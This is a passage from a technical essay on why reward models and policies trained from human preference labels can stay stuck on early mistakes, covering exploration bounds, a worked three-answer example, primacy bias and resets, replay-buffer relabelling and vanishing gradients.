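The reference policy also has to give good answers reasonably often. A failure here may not show up in Wu and colleagues' regret bound, because the bound compares the learner with the best KL-penalised policy rather than the best answer. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in a billion responses. At η = 1, the best penalised policy gives it at most about 2.7 times in a billion, so a learner that never discovers the answer has almost no regret. Kang's measure counts the missing answer, but the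 constant in the bound becomes enormous because so few comparisons include that answer.

Finally, the proofs assume exact optimisation of both the reward model and the policy, but real training takes a limited number of steps. A policy that stops short of the optimum keeps more of the reference policy's variety, which could help. But reinforcement learning may also narrow a policy too far, so that it loses answers the exact solution would keep.

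Even where every assumption holds, the constants grow very quickly with η. Wang and colleagues' limit on the squared error is informative only once it falls below 1, because the squared error can't exceed 1. With 1,000 candidates, a million rounds and 95% confidence, this takes about 28,000 rounds at η = 1 and would take more than 80 million at η = 5. Kang's constant grows faster. With pairs of answers, and rewards between −1 and 1, raising η from 1 to 3 multiplies the limit on total regret by at least several million.

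These are worst-case figures, and simulated learners do far better. Kang simulated problems with six possible answers for η = 1, 2 and 3, drawing both answers in each pair from the current policy. In all three cases, the reward model ranked the best answer first on almost every prompt well before the hundredth label. The test was nontrivial at η = 3, where the ideal policy would typically choose the best answer about 300 times as often as the runner-up. But the reference policy gave all six answers equally often, and the rewards followed a formula that used the same 25 weights for every answer, so comparing any two answers also helped to correct the scores of the other four.

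Wu and colleagues ran their simulations only at η = 1, where greedy collection did almost as well as methods with exploration bonuses. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 2,000 on a small problem with three situations and three actions, running each learner for 5,000 rounds. Greedy learning had much lower regret than the method with a bonus at small and moderate η, but higher regret at large η. They explain that when the penalty is weak, as it is at large η, a greedy learner "may remain concentrated on suboptimal actions". Their simulation used observed rewards, so it doesn't include the further difficulty of self-comparison.

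### Three answers

A small example shows how a policy can be certain to recover in theory and still be stuck in practice. Suppose there are three possible answers to a prompt. Answer C is the best and also the rarest, and unlucky early labels have given it a very low score:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
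| C | 0.05 | 2 | −2 |

Such bad luck is plausible. If the first 20 pairs come from the reference policy, C is compared with a different answer in about two of them. If that answer is B both times, C has a 7% chance of losing both comparisons. An exact fit would then push C's score down without limit, so a finite score such as −2 assumes that the fitting is limited in some way.

The policy gives each answer with a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(η × fitted reward). At η = 1, the three products are 0.45, 1.36 and 0.0068, so C appears in 0.37% of answers. If both answers in a pair come from this policy, the chance that exactly one of them is C is

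2 × 0.0037 × 0.9963 ≈ 0.0074

or about once in 135 pairs. At η = 5, C's share of answers falls to about 3 in 100 million, and a pair sets C against another answer about once in 16 million. If one answer comes from the reference policy instead, as in Wu and colleagues' algorithm, such a pair turns up about once in 20 at either setting, because the reference policy still gives C 5% of the time.

The last column of the next table gives the difference in average true reward between this policy and the one that correct scores would produce.

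| η | Pairs per useful pair, both answers from the policy | Pairs per useful pair, one answer from the reference | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 19 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 2,260 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 42,300 | 20 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 16 million | 20 | 0.94 |

A high η makes the policy follow the reward model closely, so a wrong score does more damage. The error also takes longer to correct, because the policy stops producing the answers that would reveal it.

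For large η, the number of pairs per useful pair is roughly

(π_ref(B) / (2 · π_ref(C))) · exp(η · (r̂(B) − r̂(C)))

where r̂ is the fitted reward. The difference in fitted rewards is 3 here, so each increase of 1 in η multiplies the wait by about 20. The formula also shows that η has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling η, which makes it risky to compare the η of a theorem with the η of a real system.

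The KL penalty reconciles the theorems on greedy failure with those on greedy success. Without it, a learner that always took its highest-scoring action would give only B, and C's score would never change. The penalty keeps C's probability above zero, so some later pair will eventually include C, and the lock-in is not strict. But at η = 5 with both answers drawn from the policy, each chance to correct one answer takes 16 million labels. Nobody will buy that many, so the lock-in remains in practice.

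Nearly all the delay comes before the first few useful pairs, because recovery speeds up once it begins. A judge prefers C to B 73% of the time, but the reward model predicts less than 5%, so each useful pair is likely to raise C's score considerably. If the score rises from −2 to 0, the wait for another useful pair at η = 5 drops from 16 million pairs to about 750. If it reaches 1, one pair in six compares C with another answer.

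The example assumes that comparing A with B has no effect on C's score, which might not be true of a neural network. If B beats A because it is more detailed, and C is more detailed still, then comparing A with B may raise C's score even though C is not in the comparison. This kind of generalisation made some of Slivkins and colleagues' problems self-identifiable, and it probably helps explain the quick recovery in Kang's simulations. But it could also lower C's score if C shares a feature with A that is unrelated to why A loses.

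### The exponential cost of undirected sampling

The three-answer example begins with a misleading reward model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) show in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that undirected sampling can be just as slow even without misleading labels. They study online DPO, which draws both answers from the current policy and refits the policy directly to all the comparisons so far. For some reference policies, they prove that online DPO needs a number of labels exponential in 1/β (that is, in η).

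Their proof uses two answers, *a* with a reward of 1 and *b* with a reward of ½. The reference policy gives *a* with a probability of only

ε = exp(−1/(8β))

At β = 0.01, ε is about 4 in a million. The chance that both answers in a pair are *b* is (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε. Such a pair compares *b* with itself, so every policy has the same loss on it and the reference policy still fits as well as any other. After 1/(2ε) labels, or about 134,000, there is still roughly a 37% chance that every pair has compared *b* with itself. In that case, every policy so far has fallen short of the best KL-penalised reward by at least 1/8. Halving β to 0.005 raises the number of labels from 134,000 to 36 billion.

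In the proof, the algorithm may keep the reference policy when several policies fit equally well. This is realistic because comparing a policy with itself produces no gradient, so ordinary training would leave it unchanged.

The result is a worst case in which the reference policy changes with β, giving the good answer less often when the penalty is weaker. It therefore doesn't imply that lowering β makes training exponentially slower for any particular language model. If the reference policy gave *a* 5% of the time, about one of the first ten pairs would include it.

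In the exact setting of the proof, luck with the first useful label matters a great deal. The algorithm chooses between only two policies, the reference policy and the best KL-penalised one. When a pair finally compares *a* with *b*, the judge has a 62% chance of preferring *a*. If it does, the algorithm switches to the better policy, which gives *a* almost every time. If not, the algorithm keeps the reference policy and must wait for more such pairs, which arrive about 134,000 labels apart at β = 0.01. One unlucky label could therefore separate two forked runs for hundreds of thousands of labels.

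Kim and colleagues accept this lower bound but argue that it describes only part of training. It applies to the number of labels needed to find the best answer even once, not to how fast the policy improves afterwards. Their theorem on DPO with fresh answers covers that later stage, but its minimum batch size can itself grow exponentially with the distance between the reference policy and the ideal one. The two results are consistent with each other and with the three-answer example, in which training takes a long time to find the best answer but recovers quickly afterwards.

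### Where the second answer comes from

Xie and colleagues also note that drawing both answers from the current policy can fail at small β even when the reference policy covers good answers well, so the main version of their algorithm draws one answer from the reference policy. The three-answer example is a case of this failure, since the reference policy gives C 5% of the time but the trained policy almost never does.

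In practice, though, online systems often draw both answers from the current policy. The simplest online system that Asghari and colleagues tested does this. Xie and colleagues also did it in their language-model experiments, which used a β of 0.1, although their main algorithm is designed differently. Their baseline without an exploration bonus still improved from 9.1 to 27.3 on a chat benchmark over three rounds, so undirected sampling doesn't usually stop a policy from improving. But a policy can improve a great deal and still miss a better kind of answer, and a benchmark score can't show whether this has happened.

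Comparing every answer with one from the reference policy becomes less informative as the policy improves, because the policy's answers win nearly every time. With a lead of 5 points, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a win 99.3% of the time, so most labels are predictable and contribute little to ranking the policy's own best answers. The Anthropic researchers attributed the weakness of their reward models to a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers, and this design would worsen that shortage.

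A team can get most of the protection from a small share of the labels. If one comparison in ten takes its second answer from the reference policy, then for the three-answer learner at η = 5, C appears against another answer about once in 200 pairs instead of once in 16 million. The other nine comparisons can still use the policy's current answers. This works only because the reference policy gives C fairly often. If it gave C once in a million answers, this arrangement would produce a useful pair about once in ten million, and the team would need a method that deliberately searches for unusual answers.

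## When the reward model keeps its mistake despite new labels

Suppose a comparison finally sets the underrated answer C from the earlier example against B, and the judge prefers C. The reward model had given C only a 5% chance of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a label pushes the gap between two scores with a force of

1 − P(winner preferred to loser)

so the win for C pushes with a force of 0.95. A win for B, which the model expected, pushes the other way with a force of only 0.05. One surprising label therefore counts for as much as about 20 expected ones.

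The loss function itself favours correction, so if a reward model keeps its mistake after training on new labels that correct it, the cause must lie elsewhere. Misleading old labels may outnumber the new ones. The network's weights may also be at fault, because engineers often continue training from the old weights, and early training can make a network worse at learning. Engineers can distinguish between these explanations by training a new reward model from scratch on exactly the same labels. If the new model gets the answer right, the labels were good enough and the old weights were the problem. If it makes the same mistake, resetting the old model won't help.

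### Old labels against new ones

Suppose B wins its first k comparisons with C by luck. After that, C wins 73% of the time, as the true rewards imply, and the reward model gives every label equal weight. After n new comparisons, C has won more than half of the total if

0.73n > (n + k) / 2

which happens at about n = 2.2k. Two unlucky labels take about five new ones to outvote, and ten take about 22. The fitted gap takes longer to become accurate. After 10k new comparisons it is about 0.7, when the true gap is 1. But the delay always ends if new comparisons of B and C keep arriving, so chance errors in old labels can't cause lock-in on their own.

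Old labels can also be correct and still support a bad rule. Suppose a robot's first 1,000 comparisons are each between a faster clip and a slower one, and the faster clip wins 950 times because robots that have fallen over are slow. The robot then learns to dive forward, and in 20 new comparisons a slower clip beats a dive every time. A reward model that measures only speed has to average the two sets, so it still gives the faster clip a 93% chance of winning. A model that can tell diving from walking could fit both sets, but it would have to learn the exception from 20 examples.

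A reward model made of explicit rules makes this easier to see. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, replaced the usual neural network with a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the robot's speed exceeds some threshold. The tests assign each step of behaviour to one of the tree's leaves, and each leaf has a single reward. The method uses all the comparisons to estimate a total score for each labelled trajectory. It then sets a leaf's reward to the trajectories' average score per step, weighted by how long each trajectory spent in that leaf.

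Suppose every trajectory lasts 100 steps, and two early ones that spent all their time in the "fast" leaf have scores of 50. The leaf's reward is 0.5 per step. Six later trajectories, also fast throughout, then get scores of −30. If the first two scores stay the same, the reward becomes

(2 × 50 − 6 × 30) / (8 × 100) = −0.1

The leaf's reward depends only on the labels and the current tests, so the correction takes effect immediately.

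The tests themselves can last longer. When new labels arrive, the method extends the existing tree by repeatedly adding the test that most reduces the remaining error, until the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves. If early labels led to a test for speed and later ones show that posture matters more, the tree may need a separate posture test on each side of the speed test, leaving fewer leaves for other distinctions. The method can also remove tests, so a poor early test isn't necessarily permanent. A person can also read the tree to check whether a batch of labels changed the right leaf, which is much harder with a neural network.

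### Training on from the old weights

In a neural reward model, the same weights determine both which distinctions the model makes and how it scores them. In many systems, each update starts from the previous update's weights. Asghari and colleagues' online version, for example, never restarts its reward model.

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button. They first trained a reward network on 50 demonstrations, using a method that rewards behaviour for resembling the expert's. When they fine-tuned the same network on preference labels, the robot's success rate stalled at 20%. Success reached 100% when they instead left the first network unchanged and trained a second one on preferences to add a correction to its score.

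Both versions began with the same knowledge from the demonstrations, so the content of the first reward can't explain the failure. Only the fine-tuned version had to change the old weights. Cao and colleagues attribute the failure to the switch from one loss function to another. They found that the gradient, which determines how far each update moves the weights, fell to nearly zero as soon as training switched to the preference loss, and the reward model stopped changing.

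The measurement shows that learning stopped, which could have more than one cause. The clips were 50 steps long, and the Bradley-Terry formula adds up the rewards in each clip, so a difference of 0.2 per step gives a gap of 10 and a predicted probability of 99.995%. If the labels agree with predictions that confident, the gradient is almost zero because the model has almost nothing left to learn from them. If they disagree, the loss has a large gradient with respect to the scores, and a near-zero gradient for the weights would mean that changing the weights no longer affects the scores. New labels might help in the first case, but the second requires fixing the network itself.

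Either way, the experiment shows that a reward model can stall even when the labels are good enough to teach the task to another network. It isn't evidence that early preference labels do lasting damage, because the network was first trained on demonstrations with a different loss function, while ordinary online preference training uses the same loss throughout.

### Primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a case where only the data changes. Their agents learned from known rewards rather than human preferences. Each agent had a critic, a network that estimates the future reward an action will lead to. The robot agents also had a separate policy network.

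In the first experiment, an agent was learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run. Its networks normally got one update per step of experience. The researchers collected 100 steps, updated the networks 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then returned to normal training. After almost a million more steps, the agent still had not recovered.

Nobody would train a real system that way, but an agent trained with a milder version, nine updates per step, also performed poorly throughout. The researchers then gave its stored experience to a new agent with fresh weights, which quickly reached near-optimal performance. The failing agent had collected good enough data, but its own networks could no longer learn from it. This is the same test as training a new reward model on the old labels, and here it clearly showed that the problem was in the weights.

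Their remedy was to reset some or all of the layers in the agent's networks at regular intervals, while keeping the stored experience. The scores below average the middle half of the runs, which limits the effect of outliers:

| Algorithm | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Robot control from sensor readings | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Robot control from images | 569 | 762 |

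Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Deleting the stored experience as well seriously hurt performance, so the benefit came from relearning old data with fresh weights. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and at 32 they more than doubled SAC's score. On a simulated cheetah-running task, the standard agent already did well and resets made little difference.

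On a pole-balancing task that gives a reward only near the goal, an agent made no progress even though about 2% of its stored trajectories reached the goal. An agent with resets learned the task, so the failure did not come from a lack of exploration, although it looked that way. A team that sees a policy ignoring good behaviour could easily make the same misdiagnosis and pay for more varied comparisons, when the ones it already has would be enough to train a fresh network.

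### Would a reward model have the same problem?

Unlike a critic, a reward model has some protection against its early errors, because its targets are the judges' choices, which stay the same however wrong the model is. A critic learns partly from its own estimates of later rewards, so an early error becomes part of the target for the next update. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that this amplifies the influence of the first data.

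On the other hand, reward models for robots often train many times on few labels, which is the condition that made primacy bias worse. Suppose a team holds 20 labelling sessions of equal size and follows each with the same number of updates, using labels drawn at random from all those collected so far. By the end, the first session's labels have received

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

sessions' worth of updates, while the last session's have received 1/20. The model has trained on the earliest labels 72 times as much as on the latest. A new model trained only on the final dataset would use them all equally.

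Some precautions against early mistakes may add to this risk. Christiano and colleagues pretrained their Atari reward models for 200 passes. That is far less repetition than ruined Nikishin and colleagues' agent, which trained on each step at least 1,000 times, but it still trains the models heavily on the first labels before later ones arrive. Asghari and colleagues' language system makes one small update for each new batch of 64 labels, so it should be much less exposed. Its reward model also starts from a pretrained network, but this may not protect it, because Nikishin and colleagues cite experiments in which a pretrained network learned worse from changing data than a new one did.

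### When the bias sets in

If primacy bias does affect reward models, corrections may be easier early in training than later. Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, tried to identify when an agent's networks become less open to new data. They used the trace of the Fisher information matrix,

Tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(x | w)‖²

where w stands for the network's weights and p(x | w) is the probability that the network gives to the data x. The trace is large when small changes to the weights would change those probabilities a lot.

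In the tasks with primacy bias, they found that the trace goes through two phases. It first rises sharply while the network learns from its earliest experience, which they call memorisation. It then falls while performance continues to improve, which they call reorganisation. They interpret the fall as the network consolidating what it has learned and becoming less sensitive to new information. The pattern appeared on a task with a four-legged robot but not on one with a swimming robot.

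Falzari and Sabatelli use this pattern to define the bias, so finding the pattern doesn't show that early data did any harm. The effect of resets is a better check, and it fits their account. Resets raised the four-legged robot's score from 650 to 780 but barely changed the swimmer's. Their own remedy adds random noise to the weights after every tenth update, with more noise in directions where the Fisher information is low. It raised the four-legged robot's score to 850. On a harder task with a humanoid robot, the standard agent scored 95, the agent with resets 120 and the agent with noise 150. The noise also avoided the sudden drops in performance that follow a reset. Each result comes from only five runs.

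The same measurement would be harder to interpret in a reward model. For one Bradley-Terry comparison, the Fisher information about the gap between the two scores is

P · (1 − P)

where P is the predicted chance that the first behaviour wins. This is 0.25 at a gap of 0, about 0.05 at a gap of 3, and less than 0.01 at a gap of 5. The information therefore falls whenever the model becomes more confident, including when it is right to. Yet a label that contradicts a confident prediction still pushes on the scores with almost full force. A falling trace wouldn't show that the model had stopped accepting corrections.

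A more direct experiment would be to save copies of a reward model at several points in training, give each copy the same corrective labels, and count the updates it needs to fix the same mistake. If the later copies needed many more updates than a new model trained on all the same labels, the weights would be the likely cause.

### Resetting the reward model

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied resets to preference training itself in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*. Like DUO, their method, PoLiCER, selects behaviour by how likely the current policy is to produce it.

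Heo and colleagues argue that choosing labels only for their closeness to the current policy creates a new problem. These labels give guidance about only a small region of behaviour, so the model overfits its early feedback and its estimates of value become too high.

*Actor-critic* methods, which train a policy and a critic together, are already prone to such overestimates. As *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) explains, the policy learns to choose whatever the critic rates highly, so it tends to find the actions whose value the critic overestimates. The usual protection is to train two critics and have the policy learn from the lower estimate.

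That protection doesn't work against an error in the reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates every step of a robot's dive by 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.99. Both critics learn from the same rewards, so both overestimate the long-run value of diving by about 10, and taking the lower estimate doesn't remove the error. The policy dives more, and a selection rule that follows the policy selects more comparisons between dives. As with the robot's current walk in the earlier example, those comparisons may rank the dives correctly without showing that they all score too high.

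PoLiCER therefore resets the reward model together with the critic that depends on it, and uses the critic's outputs to decide when. If only the reward model were reset, the critic would retain value estimates learned from the old rewards. The critic's outputs are also a sensible way to detect reward errors, because they add up errors that may be too small to notice at any single step.

But high values can also mean that the policy has become good, so a trigger of this kind risks resetting a correct reward model. It also works better for overrated behaviour than for underrated behaviour. If the reward model wrongly gives a good gait a low score, the critic will give it a low value too, so the value can't distinguish it from a bad gait.

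Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on locomotion and manipulation tasks. This is encouraging for resets, but PoLiCER differs from those methods in both its selection rule and its use of resets, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. A reset also can't supply missing evidence, so if every label the team has collected supports the wrong score, the new reward model will probably learn that score again.

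### A reward that started backwards

Cao and colleagues also ran an experiment that seems to show the opposite of lock-in. Their method keeps a fixed starting reward r₀ and uses preference labels to train a correction r′:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

where s is the situation and a is the action. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a similar additive correction to repair reward functions that people have written by hand.

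For the button-pressing task, one sensible starting reward increases as the arm approaches the button and as the button approaches its pressed position. Cao and colleagues reversed its sign, so it rewarded the arm for staying away. An agent trained on this reward alone could not learn the task, but with the correction it reached 100% success.

The reversed reward dominated the total score for the first 30,000 steps. But within 50,000 steps, the corrected reward agreed with nearly all of the simulated judge's choices. At the experiment's usual rate of 50 labels every 5,000 steps, that took about 500 labels. On a door-unlocking task, the method also reduced the influence of a reversed reward, though it learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no starting reward to correct.

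An error this large is easy to expose because the reversed reward ranks clips wrongly almost everywhere, including among clips in which the robot fails. If one clip leaves the arm 30 centimetres from the button and another leaves it 40 centimetres away, the judge's choice between them contradicts the reward, so the labels can help before the robot has succeeded by chance.

The error is also unusually easy to correct because the correction network receives the starting reward as an input, so it can fix every ranking by learning that a lower starting reward is better. Suppose two positions have reversed rewards of 0.4 and 0.1, and the second is truly better. If the network outputs −2 times the starting reward, its corrections are −0.8 and −0.2. The totals become −0.4 and −0.1, which correctly ranks the second position higher.

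The scale of the starting rewards also matters, because the correction always lies between −1 and 1. If the two starting rewards were 4 and 1, they would differ by 3, but the correction could change the difference by at most 2, so the wrong position would keep the higher reward however many labels arrived. Cao and colleagues prevent this by scaling down any starting reward that varies too widely.

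The experiment doesn't test primacy bias, since the wrong reward came from a fixed formula and the correction network began with fresh weights. A closer test would be to train an ordinary reward network on reversed labels until it fitted them well, then switch to correct labels and continue from the same weights. Comparing it with a new network trained on the same mixture of labels would show how much of any delay came from the old weights.

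### Why a smaller error may last longer

Another of Cao and colleagues' starting rewards had a less obvious fault. They used the language model GPT-5 to write a reward function for a two-legged robot that has to walk at one metre per second. The function included the right quantities (speed, upright posture and height) but added them together, so a robot that stood still at the right height got half the maximum reward. The true reward multiplies posture by a term that depends on speed, and would give the same robot only a sixth of the maximum.

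The written reward also gave the robot little incentive to start moving. Its speed term was almost zero at a standstill and only about 0.01 out of 1 at a quarter of the target speed. The preference labels therefore had to cancel some of the reward for standing before the robot could learn to walk. On the locomotion tasks, this kind of starting reward led to slower learning than a simple formula that rewarded only an upright torso, even though language-model rewards had worked best on the manipulation tasks.

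This error slowed learning but didn't prevent it. An error that affects fewer comparisons could take much longer to correct. In a session of 50 labels, nearly every label might contradict a reversed reward, but if an error changes the ranking of only 2% of pairs, about one of the 50 contradicts it. Yet the policy may be moving towards the behaviour that those pairs misrank, as it did with the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task.

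Mistaken labels make small errors even harder to detect. If the judge gets 10% of choices wrong, the same session contains about five false labels and only one that exposes the error. The false labels err in different directions, while those that expose the error agree with one another, so a model could separate them given enough sessions. But it could also treat the rare useful label as noise.

Cao and colleagues found that mistaken labels can quickly weaken a correction, even with a good starting reward. When their method started from the sensible hand-written reward on the button-pressing task, it reached 98.8% success with 10% of the labels reversed, but only 46.0% with 15% reversed. The starting reward still gave considerable protection, since the comparison method without one reached only 16.0% and 2.3%.

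A test with a fresh reward model would be most useful for Tien and colleagues' 50 rounds of continued labelling, where the cause of the lasting failure is unknown. If a new model trained on the final dataset had given the bad behaviour a low score, that would suggest the old weights were preserving the mistake. If it had also given the behaviour a high score, the team would have needed different comparisons, or a reward model able to make a distinction that the original had missed.

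## When the policy does not follow a corrected reward model

After new labels correct the reward model, the policy still has to change. Suppose the reward model now scores answer A one point above answer B, as it should, but a policy trained on the old scores gives A only once in a thousand responses. The usual training methods raise that probability very slowly at first, because they learn from the answers the policy gives, and the policy rarely gives A.

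In the simplest policy, a network outputs a number called a logit for each answer, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If p is the probability of A and there are only two answers, the earlier formula for how hard training pushes an answer gives this gradient on A's logit:

p · (1 − p) · (r(A) − r(B))

When the rewards differ by 1, this gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so learning starts 250 times slower.

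The next table shows how long A takes to reach 50% probability if training follows the exact gradient and B's logit stays fixed. In one unit of time, a gradient of 1 raises A's logit by 1. The last column is for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to imitate examples of A and has a gradient of 1 − p.

| Starting probability of A | Initial policy gradient | Time to 50% by policy gradient | Time to 50% by imitation |
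|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

Raising A from 0.1% to 0.2% takes half of the 1,013 units. Anyone who evaluated the policy during that time would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that the reward model still preferred B.

The slow gradient doesn't cause lock-in on its own, because it also slows the policy's move away from A. If the faulty reward model scored B one point above A, A's fall from 50% to 0.1% also took 1,013 units. Recovery takes longer than the original shift only if the mistaken gap was wider than the true one. In the earlier three-answer example, the reward model put C three points below B when it belonged one point above. With only those two answers, recovery would take three times as long as the original shift.

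Sampling makes this worse because real training estimates the gradient from only a few answers per prompt, such as the 16 in Asghari and colleagues' system. If the policy gives A once in a thousand responses, 98% of batches of 16 contain only B. All 16 scores are then equal, and the policy learns nothing from them.

The KL penalty also helps less here than the theorems on greedy collection suggest. Those theorems assume that training reaches the exact KL-penalised policy in every round, but a policy trained by gradient steps has to travel there. With the penalty, the gradient becomes

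p · (1 − p) · (r(A) − r(B) − β · (ℓ − ℓ_ref))

where ℓ is the log-odds of A under the policy, log(p/(1 − p)), and ℓ_ref is the same quantity under the reference policy. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks the penalty's pull along with everything else. If the reference policy gives A 5% of the time, the penalty strengthens the push towards A by 40% at β = 0.1, but by only 0.4% at β = 0.001.

### When the likely answers score alike

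Language models rarely give one answer almost every time, so the two-answer case may seem unrealistic. But Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the gradient also vanishes when a policy gives many different answers with similar rewards. For a single prompt, they show that

size of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · J · σ^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the answer, J measures how strongly the network's weights can affect its logits, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers. If the answers all score about 0.2, σ is close to zero and so is the gradient, even if the answers are worded very differently. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so this can happen however poor the answers are.

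Razin and colleagues expect the problem when training is meant to reverse something a model already does. Training with a corrected reward model requires this kind of reversal if the policy learned its behavior from a faulty one.

A rare answer is also hard to find, so slow learning might only reflect a lack of exploration. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to output any of several labels per example, most of them chosen at random, then rewarded a single label with 1 and every other label with −1. Reinforcement learning worked well when the rewarded label was among those the network already output. Otherwise it failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the same examples soon reached the maximum.

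They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of 1/σ², while supervised training takes only about log(1/σ). The table above shows the same pattern, since σ² equals p(1 − p) when the two rewards differ by 1.

The obvious fixes did not work in their language-model experiments. On a task of answering questions about stories, ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output all gave lower rewards. A higher learning rate enlarges the update for the whole batch, but prompts with varied rewards still dominate it. Supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning raised the average reward to 0.54. Fine-tuning on 1% of the examples for 40% of the steps gave 96% of the full benefit.

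When a policy does not follow a corrected reward model, writing a small set of good answers for it to imitate may help more than collecting more comparisons. The evidence for this is indirect. The language models tested were small and old (GPT-2 and T5), the rewards did not come from human feedback, and the narrow range of rewards came from pretraining rather than from an earlier reward error.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

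The 2025 follow-up *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* applies this result to reward models. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, while the gradient depends on how far apart it scores them. A model that scores three answers at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 is as accurate as one that scores them at 0, 0.5 and 1. But if the policy gives the three answers equally often, the variance of the first model's rewards is 2,500 times smaller.

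The paper proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is over the starting policy's answers to each prompt. A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly once training began. The proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The bound holds for improvement in the true reward as well as in the reward model's score.

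To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models and measured progress with a gold reward. They built one by moving the gold reward's scores closer together without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, yet the policy improved much more slowly with it than with learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

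After one pass, improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly an artefact of including a perfectly accurate reward model designed to make the policy improve slowly. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where learned reward models stopped improving the policy sooner and could start to make it worse.

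The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them, so a team can't expect the same benefit from multiplying every reward by ten. New comparisons of the current policy's answers may help, because they can improve both the ranking of those answers and the separation between their scores. The reward model trained entirely on comparisons of the policy's own answers had a reward variance of 0.63, twice that of the model trained on other systems' answers. But if the policy never gives the best kind of answer, better separation only moves it towards the best answers it already gives.

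The paper's last theorem, which matters most for path dependence, shows that training with the same reward model can increase true reward quickly for some starting policies and arbitrarily slowly for others, even if they all start with the same average true reward. The proof uses a reward model that gives a high score to one good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy learns quickly from this reward model if it already gives the good answer fairly often, but hardly learns at all if it almost never does.

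The two copies in a forked-run test could differ in this way. If a lucky copy gives A 5% of the time and an unlucky copy gives it 0.1% of the time, then under the same corrected reward model, the unlucky copy takes about 40 times as long to reach 50%. The gap eventually closes, but an experiment that stopped when the reward model became accurate would miss most of the delay. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate logit for every answer. In a real language model, learning about one answer also affects others, which could shorten or lengthen the delay.

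### Old rewards in a robot's memory

Robot policies can also lag behind a corrected reward model because their training data still contains rewards from the old one. Many robot systems train repeatedly on past experience in a replay buffer, where each entry records a situation, an action, the next situation and a reward. If the system stores the reward when the robot acts, the entry keeps that reward even after the reward model changes.

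Imagine that a robot's first reward model gave diving 1 point per step and upright walking 0.5. New labels then correct the score for diving to 0. If the buffer holds 19 old dive steps for every new one, the critic learns from an average reward of

(19 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 20 = 0.95

With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic assigns a value of about 95 to continuing to dive and 50 to continuing to walk, so the policy keeps diving. Unless the buffer discards its old entries, the stale rewards keep the estimated value of diving above that of walking until the robot has taken as many diving steps after the correction as it took before.

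Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, but such algorithms need far more practice. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the replay buffer and recalculated every stored reward each time the reward model changed. In the example, all the dive steps get a reward of 0 as soon as the labels correct the reward model. Recalculating the rewards takes some computing but no new labels or practice.

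Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk from 1,400 comparisons. Over ten runs, relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding a period of free exploration before the first labels improved it further. The experiment shows that a training loop can lose some of the benefit of a corrected reward model just because its stored rewards are out of date. It doesn't show whether a system without relabelling would eventually have caught up.

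Relabelling may also help a robot return to behaviour it has dropped. If the buffer still contains slow, upright steps and the reward model now scores them highly, the critic can learn their value even though the current policy never takes them. But relabelling doesn't directly correct the critic's weights, so Heo and colleagues reset the critic along with the reward model.

### Four rounds with old or fresh policies

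Most language-model training has no replay buffer, but a policy's weights can also carry old mistakes forward. In the most relevant experiment, Wolf and colleagues used a 410-million-parameter policy that had learned to follow instructions by imitation. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and a gold reward model with seven billion parameters replaced human judges.

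Each of the four rounds went as follows:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model chose between the answers.
3. A new reward model learned from these choices, in some designs together with earlier ones.
4. The policy trained on the resulting reward for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

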